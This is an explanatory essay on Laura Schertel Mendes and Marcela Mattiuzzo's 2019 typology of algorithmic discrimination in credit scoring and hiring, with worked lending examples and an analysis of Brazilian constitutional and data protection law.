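# Laura Schertel Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo on algorithmic discrimination

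## The 2019 article and its concept of algorithmic discrimination

Algorithmic discrimination is unfair treatment of people by an automated classification, such as a credit score or a program that ranks job applicants. The Brazilian lawyers Laura Schertel Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo defined the term in *Discriminação Algorítmica* (2019) and sorted its cases into four types. Their definition covers programs that use incorrect statistics. It also covers programs that use correct statistics but judge a person only as a member of a group, and these cause most of the difficulty.

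The journal *Direito Público* published Mendes and Mattiuzzo's article on 3 December 2019, in issue 90 (November and December), as an invited contribution to a group of papers on data protection and artificial intelligence. Mendes, a scholar of private law and data protection, taught civil law at the University of Brasília. She had a doctorate from the Humboldt University of Berlin and had written books on privacy and data protection in Portuguese and German. She later became rapporteur of the commission that drafted Brazil's AI bill. Mattiuzzo was a competition lawyer and a partner in the firm VMCA, and had earlier worked in the president's office at CADE, the Brazilian competition authority. She had a master's degree in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo. Her dissertation, *Algorithmic Discrimination* (2019), covers many of the same topics at greater length, and in it she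 thanks Mendes as one of her "informal advisers".

The first half of the article explains algorithms and statistical discrimination and ends with the typology. The rest reviews proposals for governing algorithms, mainly the debate over transparency. Frank Pasquale and Danielle Citron wanted the logic of scoring systems open to public inspection. Joshua Kroll and colleagues answered that disclosure is sometimes impossible and does little to help with systems that change as they learn. Mendes and Mattiuzzo ask that people keep a central role throughout, from the composition of design teams to the review of contested decisions, but they do not settle on one remedy. The title includes "fundamento legal" (legal basis), but the article does not set one out.

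### Scores, proxies and correlations

An algorithm is a sequence of instructions for completing a task, such as a cake recipe. A computer needs instructions without vague words. For example, a phone cannot dim its screen when the battery is "almost empty" until somebody specifies a percentage. Similarly, a programmer has to define the "best" flight from São Paulo to Berlin. If the programmer defines it as the route with the fewest kilometres, the program may return a flight with a bad layover even though it is working as specified.

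A lender has a worse form of this problem, because nobody can observe in advance whether an applicant will repay. So the lender builds a profile, a set of recorded traits used to predict conduct, and condenses it into a score. Mendes and Mattiuzzo treat a score as a forecast of someone's future behaviour that places the person in a risk category. Some traits in the profile are proxies for things the lender cannot see directly. The applicant's address, for example, stands in for assets or solvency.

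Correlation makes a proxy useful. The article describes it as the probability that one event happens if another does, which is a little loose, since two things correlate only when knowing about one changes the odds of the other. Neither definition requires one to cause the other. Mattiuzzo gives the example of people typing flu symptoms into a search engine. The searches don't cause flu, but they can rise and fall with it and are much easier to count. This correlation can also break down. Google's flu forecasts, which relied on it, ran into difficulty after a promising start.

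Hiring, much like lending, involves prediction. A manager reading CVs tries to predict who will do the job well, and companies such as Unilever have handed part of that work to software. Unilever's stated aim was a more diverse pool of candidates. There was reason to hope that software would discriminate less than managers do. Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite research by Lincoln Quillian in which white applicants in the United States received 36% more callbacks than black applicants and 24% more than Latinos between 1990 and 2015. But they also describe the case of Kyle Behm, who had near-perfect scores in the American university entrance exam and struggled to find work after a diagnosis of bipolar disorder. Behm took action against seven companies over a personality test they used for screening. An unusual candidate rejected by one manager can try another, but this is less likely to help if many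 employers buy the same test, and the candidate may never learn which answer led to the rejections.

Bias can enter such a system through the designer. Someone who believes that women make poor mechanical engineers may write that belief into the program, and its results will then be biased against women however good the data are. Even if the designer has no such belief, a program that finds its own correlations in past records may treat sex as a sign of aptitude if those records contain far more male than female mechanical engineers. Its results then repeat the old pattern while appearing objective.

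Mattiuzzo's dissertation adds a step between these two, which she takes from the American scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. In this step, someone decides what the program should predict. This is fairly easy for a spam filter, because a message either is spam or is not. "Good employee" has no such ready definition, and any definition the company picks may unintentionally put a group at a disadvantage. Deleting race or sex from the data does not necessarily prevent discrimination. Suppose an employer favours graduates of certain universities, and those universities have mostly white students. The university's name then carries information about race, which a program can use even if the data has no column for race.

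### Sound and unsound generalisations

To explain what is wrong with this, Mendes and Mattiuzzo draw on the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer, the economic theory of statistical discrimination, and the German jurist Gabriele Britz.

Schauer's subject is generalisation. Some generalisations are true of everyone, like the mortality of humans. Others are true of most members of a group; the article's example is that Brazilians have European ancestry. Then there is the statement that bulldogs have bad hips. It can be a fair thing to say even if most bulldogs have perfectly good hips, provided that hip trouble is more common among bulldogs than among dogs in general. With $G$ for the group and $T$ for the trait, the bulldog claim needs only

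$$P(T \mid G) > P(T),$$

and $P(T \mid G)$ may be well under one half. Schauer counts all of these as sound. "Aries are impulsive" is unsound, because there is no evidence that people born between 21 March and 20 April are more impulsive than anyone else. Mendes and Mattiuzzo put the nineteenth-century criminologist Cesare Lombroso in the same class, for his theory that long arms and a lopsided skull mark out the born criminal.

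Credit models rely on claims like the one about bulldogs. An applicant's address can lower their score because default is somewhat more common in that neighbourhood, even though most residents pay their debts.

Schauer observes that in ordinary speech people use "prejudice" both for generalisations with no support and for sound ones that are not true of everybody. The article's example is the remark that gay men have HIV. Mendes and Mattiuzzo accept that statistical evidence supports it, but it is untrue of a great many gay men, and people still consider it prejudiced. According to a law-journal review of Schauer's 2003 book, *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, he focuses mostly on decisions based on largely accurate proxies and defends them on pragmatic grounds. Mendes and Mattiuzzo use his categories but do not fully share his confidence in sound generalisations.

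### Phelps, Arrow and the feedback loop

Economists had a theory of accurate generalisation about people long before credit scoring became digital. In *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, Fang and Moro (2010) describe statistical discrimination as using observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that matter to the outcome. These models don't require anyone to dislike anyone else, unlike Gary Becker's earlier theory, in which some people have a "taste" for discrimination and will pay to indulge it.

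Edmund Phelps's model of 1972 shows how it happens. An employer cannot see a worker's skill $q$, only a test result $\theta$, which equals skill plus random error. The employer also knows the worker's group $j$, whose average skill is $\mu_j$. If skill and error both follow normal distributions, with variances $\sigma_j^2$ and $\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2$, the best estimate of the worker's skill is

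$$E(q \mid \theta) = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\theta + \frac{\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}{\sigma_j^2+\sigma_{\varepsilon j}^2}\,\mu_j .$$

This is a weighted average of the person's own result and the group's mean. Suppose the two variances are equal and two applicants both score 80, one from a group that averages 70 and the other from a group that averages 60. The employer rates them at 75 and 70. It treats them differently despite identical evidence about each of them, and it has made no mistake. A more precise test would help, because the weight on the group mean falls towards zero as precision increases.

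Phelps took the difference between groups as given. In 1973, Kenneth Arrow showed how a difference could arise between groups that start out alike. If employers believe that few members of a group are skilled, its members gain less from training, so fewer of them train and the belief becomes true.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo take the distinction between endogenous and exogenous traits from this literature. Sex is an endogenous trait when an employer prefers men because women, on average, have more often put family before career. Women have done more of the child-rearing partly because employers offered them fewer careers, so the refusal to hire them helps to produce the statistic that justifies it. In car insurance, sex is exogenous. Young men pay more than young women because they have more accidents, and the higher premium does not cause those accidents. Mendes and Mattiuzzo add that discrimination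 on an endogenous trait can be inefficient, since without the initial assumption employers would have hired more qualified women and productivity might have been higher.

The distinction depends on whether the treatment feeds back into the outcome, and showing that takes evidence. It does not depend on the trait, such as sex or age, because the same trait falls on different sides in the two examples. Fang and Moro place almost the same account of women and child-rearing under Phelps, among the models that take the difference between groups as given. Mendes and Mattiuzzo's reading is better if lack of opportunity really does cause the difference, but they assert this without offering data.

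Another weakness of relying on the classic theory is that it assumes a rational decision-maker, when an employer may be wrong about women. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) surveys newer models that allow for biased behaviour and mistaken beliefs. In Schauer's terms, such an employer has moved from a sound generalisation to an unsound one while feeling just as reasonable.

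### Britz and the atypical case

Economists ask whether a generalisation is rational and leave the question of fairness to others. On fairness, Mendes and Mattiuzzo draw on Gabriele Britz, a professor of public law at Giessen. (They cite a 2008 work, but their reference list gives only her 2007 book.) The central example in Britz's *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit versus Generalisierung* ("individual justice versus generalisation", 2008) is a rule that grounds commercial pilots at 65. The rule refers to age, but its purpose is to keep unfit pilots out of the cockpit, so a fit pilot of 66 loses a job that an equally fit pilot of 64 keeps. Britz calls this *Generalisierungsunrecht*, the injustice of generalisation, and it always falls on the atypical case.

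Britz's definition of statistical discrimination has four elements: someone treats one person or group better or worse than another; the treatment depends on a personal trait, such as age or nationality; the decision-maker chose that trait because of a real or supposed statistical link with another property; and that other property is the true target. Britz calls the trait used the proxy trait and the target the main trait. A landlord who turns away gay tenants out of dislike falls outside the definition because he is targeting their sexual orientation itself, not using it as a proxy for something else.

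Mendes and Mattiuzzo apply this to credit. The main trait is solvency, which is hard to measure, and the proxy trait is an address in a poor area. The atypical case is a resident who could comfortably repay but whose finances nobody checks.

### The definition, and why it includes correct statistics

Mendes and Mattiuzzo use "algorithmic discrimination" for two situations. In one, the automated classification rests on statistically unsound claims. In the other, it rests on statistically sound claims but treats the individual only as part of a group. They include the second because a classification can be statistically consistent and, in some cases, still unjust. A definition limited to errors would miss both Britz's pilot, who shows this for one person, and the woman whom employers pass over, who shows it for a whole group.

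Taken literally, though, the definition covers too much. Every score treats people as members of groups, so every score would be discriminatory, including the scoring of young men for car insurance, which Mendes and Mattiuzzo think may be acceptable. Only the words "in some cases" limit the definition. It is better read as describing where unfairness can occur, with the four types as an attempt to say where it does. Part of the problem is the word "discrimination". In her dissertation, Mattiuzzo often uses "discriminate" in the neutral sense of telling things apart and holds that discrimination is not always harmful or illegal, whereas in the article the word usually implies blame.

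### Can anyone be judged purely as an individual?

The objection to correct statistics rests on the moral premise that people deserve to be judged as individuals. Schauer thinks this cannot be right as a general rule, because no legal system could work that way. The law bars all fifteen-year-olds from voting, though some would vote responsibly, and applies the same speed limit to every driver, though some are safe at speeds that would kill others. Schauer gave an example from outside the law when he told Harvard Magazine, in *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004), that "Decision-making by generalization is the stock in trade of the insurance industry". He admitted to the Harvard Gazette (2003) that his defence of stereotyping put him in a minority among legal thinkers.

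Mattiuzzo also retells his more radical argument. A vehicle hits a car and drives off, and the car's passenger, who is blind, testifies that the vehicle sounded like a bus. His testimony rests on a generalisation, that most sounds of this kind have in his experience come from buses, even though it looks like direct evidence about one event. Judging case by case is therefore not a clean alternative to statistics. Mattiuzzo concludes that one should examine the content of a generalisation instead of objecting to generalisation as such.

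The argument that generalisation is unavoidable succeeds against anyone who objects to all generalisations, but it is weaker as a defence of a particular credit score. The witness generalises from a sound that this vehicle made at this crossing, and he would have heard something else if a motorcycle had hit the car. A lender who relies on an address draws the same conclusion about everyone in the street, whatever they earn and however they have handled their debts. If the lender could check income and payment history but does not, it cannot defend the score by saying that generalisation is unavoidable.

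Voting ages are also a weak precedent for generalisations by private companies, because a legislature sets them in public and everyone who lives long enough gets past them. Britz notes that German lawyers developed their doctrine on generalising rules mainly for tax law, and she doubts that it transfers easily to private decisions based on personal traits. Mattiuzzo makes an exception for criminal punishment. She writes that it would be wrong to imprison someone because of statistics about their group, however reliable, and just as wrong to let a guilty person off because their group seldom offends.

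## The four types of algorithmic discrimination

Mendes and Mattiuzzo name four types of algorithmic discrimination after what goes wrong: a statistical error, a generalisation, the use of sensitive information, or a limit on the exercise of rights. Only the first requires a mistake in the data or the code, and a perfectly accurate model can discriminate in any of the other three ways.

A hypothetical lender can illustrate all four types. It receives 1,000 applications from one district, and 200 of these applicants would default on a loan. The citywide default rate is one in ten, so the district is riskier, and the claim that its residents are bad risks is sound in Schauer's sense even though it is false of most of them. If the lender refuses everyone in the district, it avoids 200 bad loans but denies credit to 800 people who would have repaid.

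### Statistical error

Discrimination by statistical error covers any statistical mistake, from wrongly collected data to code that skips part of the data or counts it incorrectly. Mendes and Mattiuzzo attribute it to the engineers or data scientists who designed the system. They cite a report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, which found that between 10% and 21% of credit reports contained errors, depending on the kind of error. Someone placed in the wrong risk category because of such an error can lose a lot of money. However, the figures count errors in reports, and not every error changes a lending decision.

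Suppose only 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants would default. The lender believes the number is 200 because its program records cash payments a month late, and people in this district mostly pay in cash. The district is then no riskier than the rest of the city, and 900 reliable people have lost access to credit because of a bug. The lender can fix this by correcting the records and scoring everyone again. Nobody has to weigh the lender's interests against the applicants', because the lender is losing good customers too.

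### Generalisation

In this type of discrimination, the data are right and the model works well, but it is wrong about certain people. Mendes and Mattiuzzo again use the example of the solvent applicant from a poor neighbourhood, specifying that the model has no information about this person except the address. They consider such mistakes part of any exercise in probability, since some people do not fit the average even when a result is statistically relevant. They add in a footnote that spurious correlations can cause these mistakes, as can a simple lack of information about the person.

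This is the case of the lender as first described, which refused 800 reliable applicants. The fix is to collect more information about each applicant. Suppose the lender asks for proof of income and a payment history. It then approves 700 people, of whom 35 default, and refuses 300, of whom 165 would have defaulted. It now refuses 135 reliable people instead of 800. More data might reduce that number further, but it is very unlikely to reach zero.

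### Use of sensitive information

This type of discrimination relies on data or proxies that the law protects, even though the prediction may be correct. An example is a Brazilian credit score that takes religion into account, which the Credit Information Act of 2011 forbids. Mendes and Mattiuzzo argue that traits such as nationality, gender, age and sexual identity are close to the core of a person's identity and do not change (which is not quite true of age or nationality). These traits also mark out groups with a history of unequal treatment, and automated decisions based on them can make it harder for members to escape a bad position. This type harms everyone in the group, not just atypical members as generalisation does.

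A classification that uses sensitive data belongs to this type only if it also relies on an endogenous trait, meaning one caught in a feedback loop, or singles out a historically discriminated group. Charging young men more for car insurance does neither, so it falls outside this type even if gender counts as sensitive data.

The extra condition makes this category narrower than the statute Mendes and Mattiuzzo use to illustrate it, as the example of religion shows. A lender that lowered Catholics' credit scores because of their religion would break Brazil's Credit Information Act, which bars sensitive data from credit scoring whatever the group's history. But Catholics in Brazil are not a historically discriminated group. Unless the low scores themselves caused more Catholics to default, Mendes and Mattiuzzo would have to say that the lender had acted illegally without committing this type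 of discrimination.

Suppose 300 of the invented lender's 1,000 applicants belong to a religion with a long history of persecution. Of these, 75 (25%) would default, compared with 125 (about 18%) of the other 700. The lender refuses all 300. The 225 who would have repaid are victims, and on Mendes and Mattiuzzo's reasoning so are the 75 who would have defaulted, because the lender has held their religion against them. If the lender asked for payslips, it would wrongly refuse fewer people, but it would still count religion against every member. It has to stop using religion and any proxy for it.

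### Limitation of the exercise of rights

The last type depends on how the information relates to a right. If the two are closely connected and using the information restricts the right too much, Mendes and Mattiuzzo consider that use probably discriminatory, even if the statistics are correct and the data are not sensitive.

Their main example is from Germany, where credit bureaus lowered the scores of people who exercised their legal right to look up their own scores. The bureaus had inferred from statistics that people who checked often were more likely to default. After the practice came to light, Germany amended the Federal Data Protection Act then in force, which predated the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. The amended section 6(3) prohibited using a person's exercise of rights under the Act to their disadvantage. Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not name a bureau or say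 how many points a person lost per query.

Penalizing people for checking their credit scores is harmful because it deters them from using their right of access, even though they are not a group in the sense that women or Catholics are. That right lets people find mistakes in their files, so the penalty also makes statistical errors harder to discover.

Mendes and Mattiuzzo add a second example, from Schauer. Charging young men more than young women seems less acceptable for health insurance than for car insurance, because health insurance helps people to realise their right to health. Schauer calls the problem exclusion, not discrimination. The example also differs from the German case, in which the bureaus used a record of someone exercising a right. The health insurer uses an ordinary fact about a person to set the price of something to which they arguably have a right. If the type includes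 both cases, its only limit is the phrase "too much", and it could extend to housing, education and perhaps credit itself.

Suppose that 100 of the lender's 1,000 applicants have asked to see their files, and that 30% of them would default, compared with about 19% of the other applicants. If the lender deducts points for asking, it harms those 100 people and anyone who hears about the penalty and doesn't check their file as a result. Better data would not help, since the correlation is real. The remedy is a rule like Germany's, which forbids the lender to use the fact that an applicant asked.

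### The five types in Mattiuzzo's dissertation

In her dissertation, Mattiuzzo classifies algorithmic discrimination differently. She first asks whether the statistics are sound. If they are not, she treats the discrimination as unlawful, though she admits that legislation in Brazil and elsewhere does not always contain such a rule. Discrimination based on sound statistics is unlawful only if it lacks a legal justification.

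| Type in Mattiuzzo's dissertation | Statistics | Closest type in Mendes and Mattiuzzo |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by faulty collection or design | Unsound | Statistical error |
| Discrimination by reproduction | Unsound | None |
| Discrimination by misleading correlation | Unsound | Generalisation |
| Discrimination by use of sensitive information | Sound | Use of sensitive information |
| Discrimination by association with the fulfilment of rights | Sound | Limitation of the exercise of rights |

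Mattiuzzo illustrates faulty collection or design with two American cases from the legal scholar Danielle Citron. Between 2003 and January 2006, more than half of the tens of thousands of "No Fly" matches sent to the Terrorist Screening Center were misidentifications, because the database contained faulty information. In Colorado, programmers mistranslated welfare rules into code. Their system cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, in violation of state law, and gave food stamps to college students who had not worked the hours federal law required.

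Discrimination by reproduction has no counterpart in the article's list, although the introduction describes the problem. Mattiuzzo's example is a technology firm that programs software to find data scientists who resemble its current staff. Most of the staff are men, so the software prefers men, even though it has no bug and the data contain no false entries. She classes the result as unsound because the sample is biased, but this treats two situations that need different remedies as one. If the firm's records leave out women who did the job well, the sample misrepresents the population and better data would correct it. If the records accurately reflect a profession that kept women out, more data of the same kind will only confirm the pattern, and the firm has to change what it asks the software to look for.

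The two texts conflict on misleading correlation. In the dissertation, Jane Doe buys heart medicine every week because it also works on her bunions, and a health insurer charges her as a cardiac patient. Mattiuzzo calls this unsound. By Schauer's test it looks sound, since people who buy heart medicine are surely more likely than others to have heart disease, and Jane Doe is an atypical case. The article describes cases like hers as statistically correct, which is the better account.

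The condition about endogenous traits and historically discriminated groups also moves from the rights type in the dissertation to the sensitive information type in the article. The article's arrangement deals better with the German credit bureaus, because a person who checked their score doesn't have to show either membership of a historically discriminated group or a feedback loop, as the dissertation's version would require. Such a loop could arise if a lower score led to more expensive loans and so to more defaults.

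### When is an accurate generalisation unlawful?

Every probabilistic model misclassifies someone. If that were enough to make a model unlawful, as Mattiuzzo's treatment of Jane Doe implies, lenders could not use such models at all. The article avoids this result by adding "in some cases", but does not specify which cases.

The invented lender suggests one way to draw the line. Suppose it earns 100 reais on each loan that a customer repays and loses 500 on each default. Lending to all 1,000 applicants would then bring in

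$$800 \times 100 - 200 \times 500 = -20{,}000 \text{ reais},$$

so a lender that knows only the address is right, commercially, to refuse everyone. With income and payment records it approves 700 people and earns

$$665 \times 100 - 35 \times 500 = 49{,}000 \text{ reais}.$$

Checking is therefore profitable if it costs less than 49 reais per applicant. Below that price, a lender that relies on the address alone has no good excuse for turning away 665 reliable people whom it could serve at a profit. Above that price, the lender would rather refuse everyone and will check only if the law requires it. Whether the law should require checks depends on how much the reliable applicants lose without the loan.

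Mendes and Mattiuzzo do not set out a test of this kind, but their footnote about missing information suggests one. An argument in Mattiuzzo's dissertation, about armies that excluded women for lacking upper-body strength, does too. Teamwork, resilience and psychological stability also matter in a soldier, and nobody can infer them from gender. She concludes that decision-makers who rely on a sensitive trait often ignore alternatives that are just as reliable and do less damage. The same reasoning applies to an address, but it does not help the 135 reliable people whom the lender refuses even after checking. Their practical remedy is a chance to contest the decision.

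### A neutral proxy for race

An address can also be a proxy for race. It might then belong under generalisation, where Mendes and Mattiuzzo put their own address example, or under sensitive information, whose definition mentions proxies.

*An experiment on the mechanisms of racial bias in ML-based credit scoring* (Vilarino and Vicente, 2020) shows how strong the link can be in Brazil. The researchers built a model from real credit data on 98,698 people. Its ten inputs covered age, credit and financial history, payment habits and the first three digits of the eight-digit postcode. Race was not an input, and the researchers had no racial data on individuals. The model predicted whether someone would fall more than 90 days behind on a payment of over 100 reais within a year, as 34.5% of the people in the data did. The researchers trained it on 72,271 people and tested it on the rest.

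They then measured how much each input contributed to each prediction, using a technique called SHAP. For an input $i$ among the set $N$ of all inputs, the contribution is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{f(x_{S\cup\{i\}})-f(x_S)}{\binom{|N|-1}{|S|}},$$

where $f(x_S)$ is the model's expected prediction when it knows only the inputs in $S$. In other words, the method adds the postcode to every possible combination of the other inputs and averages the change in the prediction.

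Vilarino and Vicente averaged the postcode's contribution for each area and compared it with the share of residents who did not describe themselves as white in the 2010 census. The correlation was 83%. The model's average predicted risk had a much weaker correlation with that share, at 48%. They then changed only the postcodes of people in the state of São Paulo, where 36% of residents are not white, to one in Bahia, where the figure is 78%. Scores fell in 99.8% of cases. Finally, they replaced the postcode with the area's non-white share and retrained the model. Its error rates were virtually identical to the original model's at every cut-off.

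This is strong evidence that location and racial composition had the same effect in this model. It is weaker evidence of why, because São Paulo and Bahia differ in wealth as well as race, and the experiment does not separate the two. Vilarino and Vicente accept that the two models may look equivalent for other reasons. Their model was also an experiment, and no lender is known to have used it.

None of the four types clearly fits this case. There was no statistical error, since the postcode was among the inputs that contributed most to the model's performance. Generalisation covers the use of an address, but it concerns atypical residents, and the move to Bahia lowered almost everyone's score. Sensitive information comes closest, because black Brazilians are a historically discriminated group. However, Mendes and Mattiuzzo write of "legally protected" data or proxies, and an address is not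 on the data protection law's list of sensitive data. They also do not say how closely a proxy has to track race. Accepting any correlation would make almost every input suspect in a country as unequal as Brazil, while three digits of a postcode would not qualify if a proxy had to reveal an individual's race.

Mattiuzzo comes close to the problem when she observes that neutral inputs, such as the songs people listen to, can produce sensitive outputs, such as a guess at their politics. She finds Brazilian law unclear on whether its limits apply to such outputs. But a credit model outputs a probability of default, not a race, so even a rule about sensitive outputs would not apply to it.

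The use of postcodes in credit analysis fits better under indirect discrimination, the legal term for disadvantage that a group suffers from an apparently neutral criterion without a legitimate justification. The test is whom the postcode harms and whether the lender can justify using it, regardless of whether it counts as sensitive data. In *Entre dados e direitos*, Rodrigues and Sparemberger (2025) present a classification, which they credit to Leal and Paulo, that puts postcodes in credit analysis under this heading. Its other headings are direct discrimination, proxies, exclusion from the data and feedback loops. The chapter is not very reliable. It attributes the 2019 article by Laura Schertel Mendes and Marcela Mattiuzzo to Pedro Mendes and Marina Mattiuzzo, and it treats proxies both as a separate type and as a subcategory of indirect discrimination.

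### Adoption and criticism

In *Discriminação algorítmica no Brasil*, the Brazilian scholars Sainz, Gabardo and Ongaratto (2024) reviewed 36 legal research publications and found no agreed classification of algorithmic discrimination. They called Mendes and Mattiuzzo's proposal innovative and restated its four types, but broadened two of them. They count samples that under-represent a social group as statistical error, so the typology now covers part of what Mattiuzzo calls "reproduction". They also extend the sensitive-information type to models that ignore a sensitive trait when a fair result depends on it. This is a large change, because a lender could then commit this type of discrimination by leaving race out of its model as well as by including it.

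About 69% of the publications that Sainz and colleagues reviewed mention at least one case of algorithmic racism. The 2019 article has no separate type for race, but several scholars start from race, or from inequality more broadly. Machado and Ferreira Júnior, in *Racismo algorítmico e sociedade de plataformas*, treat racism as a structural phenomenon that automated systems reproduce and intensify. Martins (2026), in *A especial proteção a grupos estruturalmente discriminados*, takes a similar view of discrimination in general. She accepts that generalisations wrong atypical people, but distinguishes this from decisions that reinforce an existing stigma. She thinks the remedy must include measures against discrimination outside computing, because the biased data come from there.

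The constitutional lawyer Wallace Corbo goes further in *Constituição, discriminação e o ambiente digital* (2025). Corbo argues that discrimination in Brazilian constitutional law means denying a vulnerable group the equal enjoyment of rights, and that the word no longer suits every distinction a law might draw. Corbo borrows an example from the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis, in which a program that sets wages learns from salary data. Because the data accurately show that women earn less, the program continues to pay them less.

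Mendes and Mattiuzzo can partly answer the structural view. They say that accurate statistics can be unjust, and their condition about historically discriminated groups would cover the women in this example if the program used sex as an input. If the program used job titles or career breaks instead, they would face the same difficulty as with the postcode. Corbo's definition handles that case more easily, but under it a solvent applicant who lives in a poor district and belongs to no vulnerable group would have no claim of discrimination, however carelessly the lender had judged them.

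## The basis in the Constitution and the data protection law

In their 2019 article, Mendes and Mattiuzzo cite the Credit Information Act and Brazil's General Data Protection Law (LGPD) only in passing and make no constitutional argument. Readers looking for the legal basis named in its title need chapter 3 of Mattiuzzo's dissertation, or a later chapter on the LGPD that the two wrote with Mônica Fujimoto. The dissertation starts from the constitutional right to equality and then works through the statutes. It dates from early 2019, shortly before Congress amended both Acts, so some of its legal detail is out of date.

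### Equality between private parties

Under Article 5 of the Brazilian Constitution, everyone is equal before the law "without distinction of any nature". Constitutional rights traditionally bind the state, so a citizen can clearly rely on this article against the government. But most scoring and hiring software belongs to companies. Lawyers call the effect of constitutional rights between private parties "horizontal effect", and Mattiuzzo compares how three countries deal with it.

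American courts mostly refuse to apply constitutional rights between private parties unless the state is somehow involved. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), neighbours in St. Louis had agreed to keep black and Asian families out. The Supreme Court held that state courts could not enforce the agreement, because enforcement would be an act of the state. German courts apply constitutional rights indirectly, by interpreting private law in light of them. When a Hamburg court held Erich Lüth liable for organising a boycott of a film, the Constitutional Court reversed the decision because the lower court had read the Civil Code without regard to free speech.

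Brazil's Supreme Court goes furthest and applies fundamental rights directly. Paula Gorzoni found 18 cases in which the court expressly debated the point; it applied the rights in 15, declined in two and did not reach the merits in one. A rejected loan applicant could therefore invoke Article 5 against a bank even if Congress had never passed a data protection law.

The reasoning behind this practice is weaker than the practice itself. Some Brazilian authors rely on a clause in Article 5 that gives fundamental rights "immediate application". Virgílio Afonso da Silva, who supervised the dissertation, replies that the clause does not specify which relationships those rights govern. Mattiuzzo relies on the case law instead, but concedes that the justices often reach the same result for different reasons.

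Even if the right to equality has direct effect between private parties, a court still has to weigh it against private autonomy, including the lender's freedom to choose its customers. Many scholars give autonomy less weight when the weaker party had little real choice. Mattiuzzo notes that real choice is hard to establish online, where people accept terms they don't understand because they need the service. This favours the loan applicant, but a judge would still have to decide how accurate a score must be and what else the lender should have checked. Mattiuzzo admits that it is hard to predict how Brazilian courts would handle such a claim.

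In an early case, the travel website Decolar.com varied its prices and offers according to where the customer was. The company cited exchange rates and differences between legal systems, but the National Consumer Secretariat rejected these explanations and found the practice abusive under the Consumer Protection Code. Prosecutors in Rio de Janeiro also brought a class action against the company, based primarily on constitutional equality. No court had given a final ruling when Mattiuzzo wrote. The officials objected to an unjustified distinction by location, whether or not it affected a historically discriminated group. A solvent applicant from a poor district could make a similar argument.

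### The data protection law and the four types

The LGPD gives courts more to work with. Brazil's lower house publishes the amended text, the Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018* (2018), which includes changes up to February 2026. Its general rule against discrimination, Article 6, IX, applies to all four of Mendes and Mattiuzzo's types. Other provisions of the LGPD and the Credit Information Act correspond to particular types:

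| Type | LGPD | Credit Information Act |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | Data quality (Art. 6, V) and correction (Art. 18, III) | Accuracy (Art. 3, §1) and correction (Art. 5, III) |
| Generalisation | Review of automated decisions (Art. 20) | Review of automated decisions (Art. 5, VI) |
| Use of sensitive information | Limits on sensitive data (Arts. 5, II and 11) | Ban on sensitive data (Art. 3, §3) |
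| Limitation of the exercise of rights | Ban on using the exercise of rights against a person (Art. 21) | No specific rule |

Article 6, IX prohibits processing personal data for "illicit or abusive" discriminatory purposes. The two adjectives imply that some discriminatory purposes are lawful, which fits the typology, since an insurer that charges young men more also discriminates in the neutral sense. The word "purposes" (*fins*) is harder to interpret because, as Mattiuzzo observes, algorithmic discrimination often happens without intent. A lender whose model gives lower scores to mostly black neighbourhoods may only want to avoid defaults. Mattiuzzo concludes that the rule needs an explanation of how a purpose can be abusive when nobody meant to discriminate, but she does not provide one.

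"Abusive" in the LGPD may have the same sense as in Article 187 of the Civil Code, which treats the exercise of a right as unlawful if it clearly exceeds the limits set by the right's economic or social purpose or by good faith. If so, an applicant need not prove a hostile motive. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has used Article 187 to impose strict liability (liability without fault) for unlawful credit scoring. A lender could still object that the LGPD's Article 6, IX requires an abusive *purpose*, and that avoiding bad loans is a legitimate one.

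Two neighbouring principles avoid this difficulty because neither depends on the purpose of the processing. Article 6, VIII requires measures to prevent harm from data processing, and Article 6, X requires companies to demonstrate that their compliance measures work. A lender that has never tested its model for racial effects would struggle to show that it had tried to prevent them. These principles seem a firmer basis for claims about unintended discrimination, although neither mentions discrimination by name.

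Article 6, V addresses statistical error by guaranteeing that data are accurate, clear, relevant and up to date. The invented lender that recorded cash payments a month late would breach it. But if the records are right and the code miscounts them, only the score is wrong, and Mattiuzzo found no Brazilian rule that requires the model itself to be statistically sound. In Germany, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act requires credit scores to rest on a scientifically recognised statistical method. One defence of the Brazilian gap is that lenders already have a reason to be accurate, because they lose money when they reject good customers, but Mattiuzzo points out that public bodies do not face the same pressure.

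The same German section forbids scores based only on address data and requires that the person be told if a score uses any address data. It would therefore prohibit the score in Mendes and Mattiuzzo's main example of generalisation, which rests on the address alone. The LGPD has no equivalent. Its guarantee that data will be relevant does not help much, since an address may well be relevant to the risk of default. The atypical applicant must rely mainly on asking for a review.

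### Sensitive data and the exercise of rights

Article 5, II of the LGPD defines sensitive data as genetic and biometric data, and data on racial or ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion, health, sex life, or membership of a trade union or a religious, philosophical or political organisation. The list omits gender, age and nationality, which Mendes and Mattiuzzo count among the classic discriminatory traits. An employer that rates women lower may violate the constitutional right to equality or Article 6, IX, but the special rules on sensitive data do not apply.

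Those rules, in Article 11, mainly govern when a company may process sensitive data. The company needs the person's specific and separate consent, or it must show that the processing is indispensable for one of a short list of reasons. "Protection of credit" and a company's "legitimate interests" can justify the use of ordinary data under Article 7, but neither is on the list in Article 11. Once a person has consented, Article 11 does little to stop the company from using the information against them, and the person has to rely on Article 6, IX instead. Health insurance is an exception, because Article 11, §5 forbids health plans to use health data to select risks, even with consent.

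Sensitive facts can also be inferred from ordinary data. Article 11 covers any processing that "reveals" sensitive data and may harm the person, subject to more specific legislation. This partly answers Mattiuzzo's doubt about guessing someone's politics from the songs they listen to, since a company that made the guess would have revealed a political opinion. Under Article 12, §2, data used to build an identified person's behavioural profile can also count as personal data.

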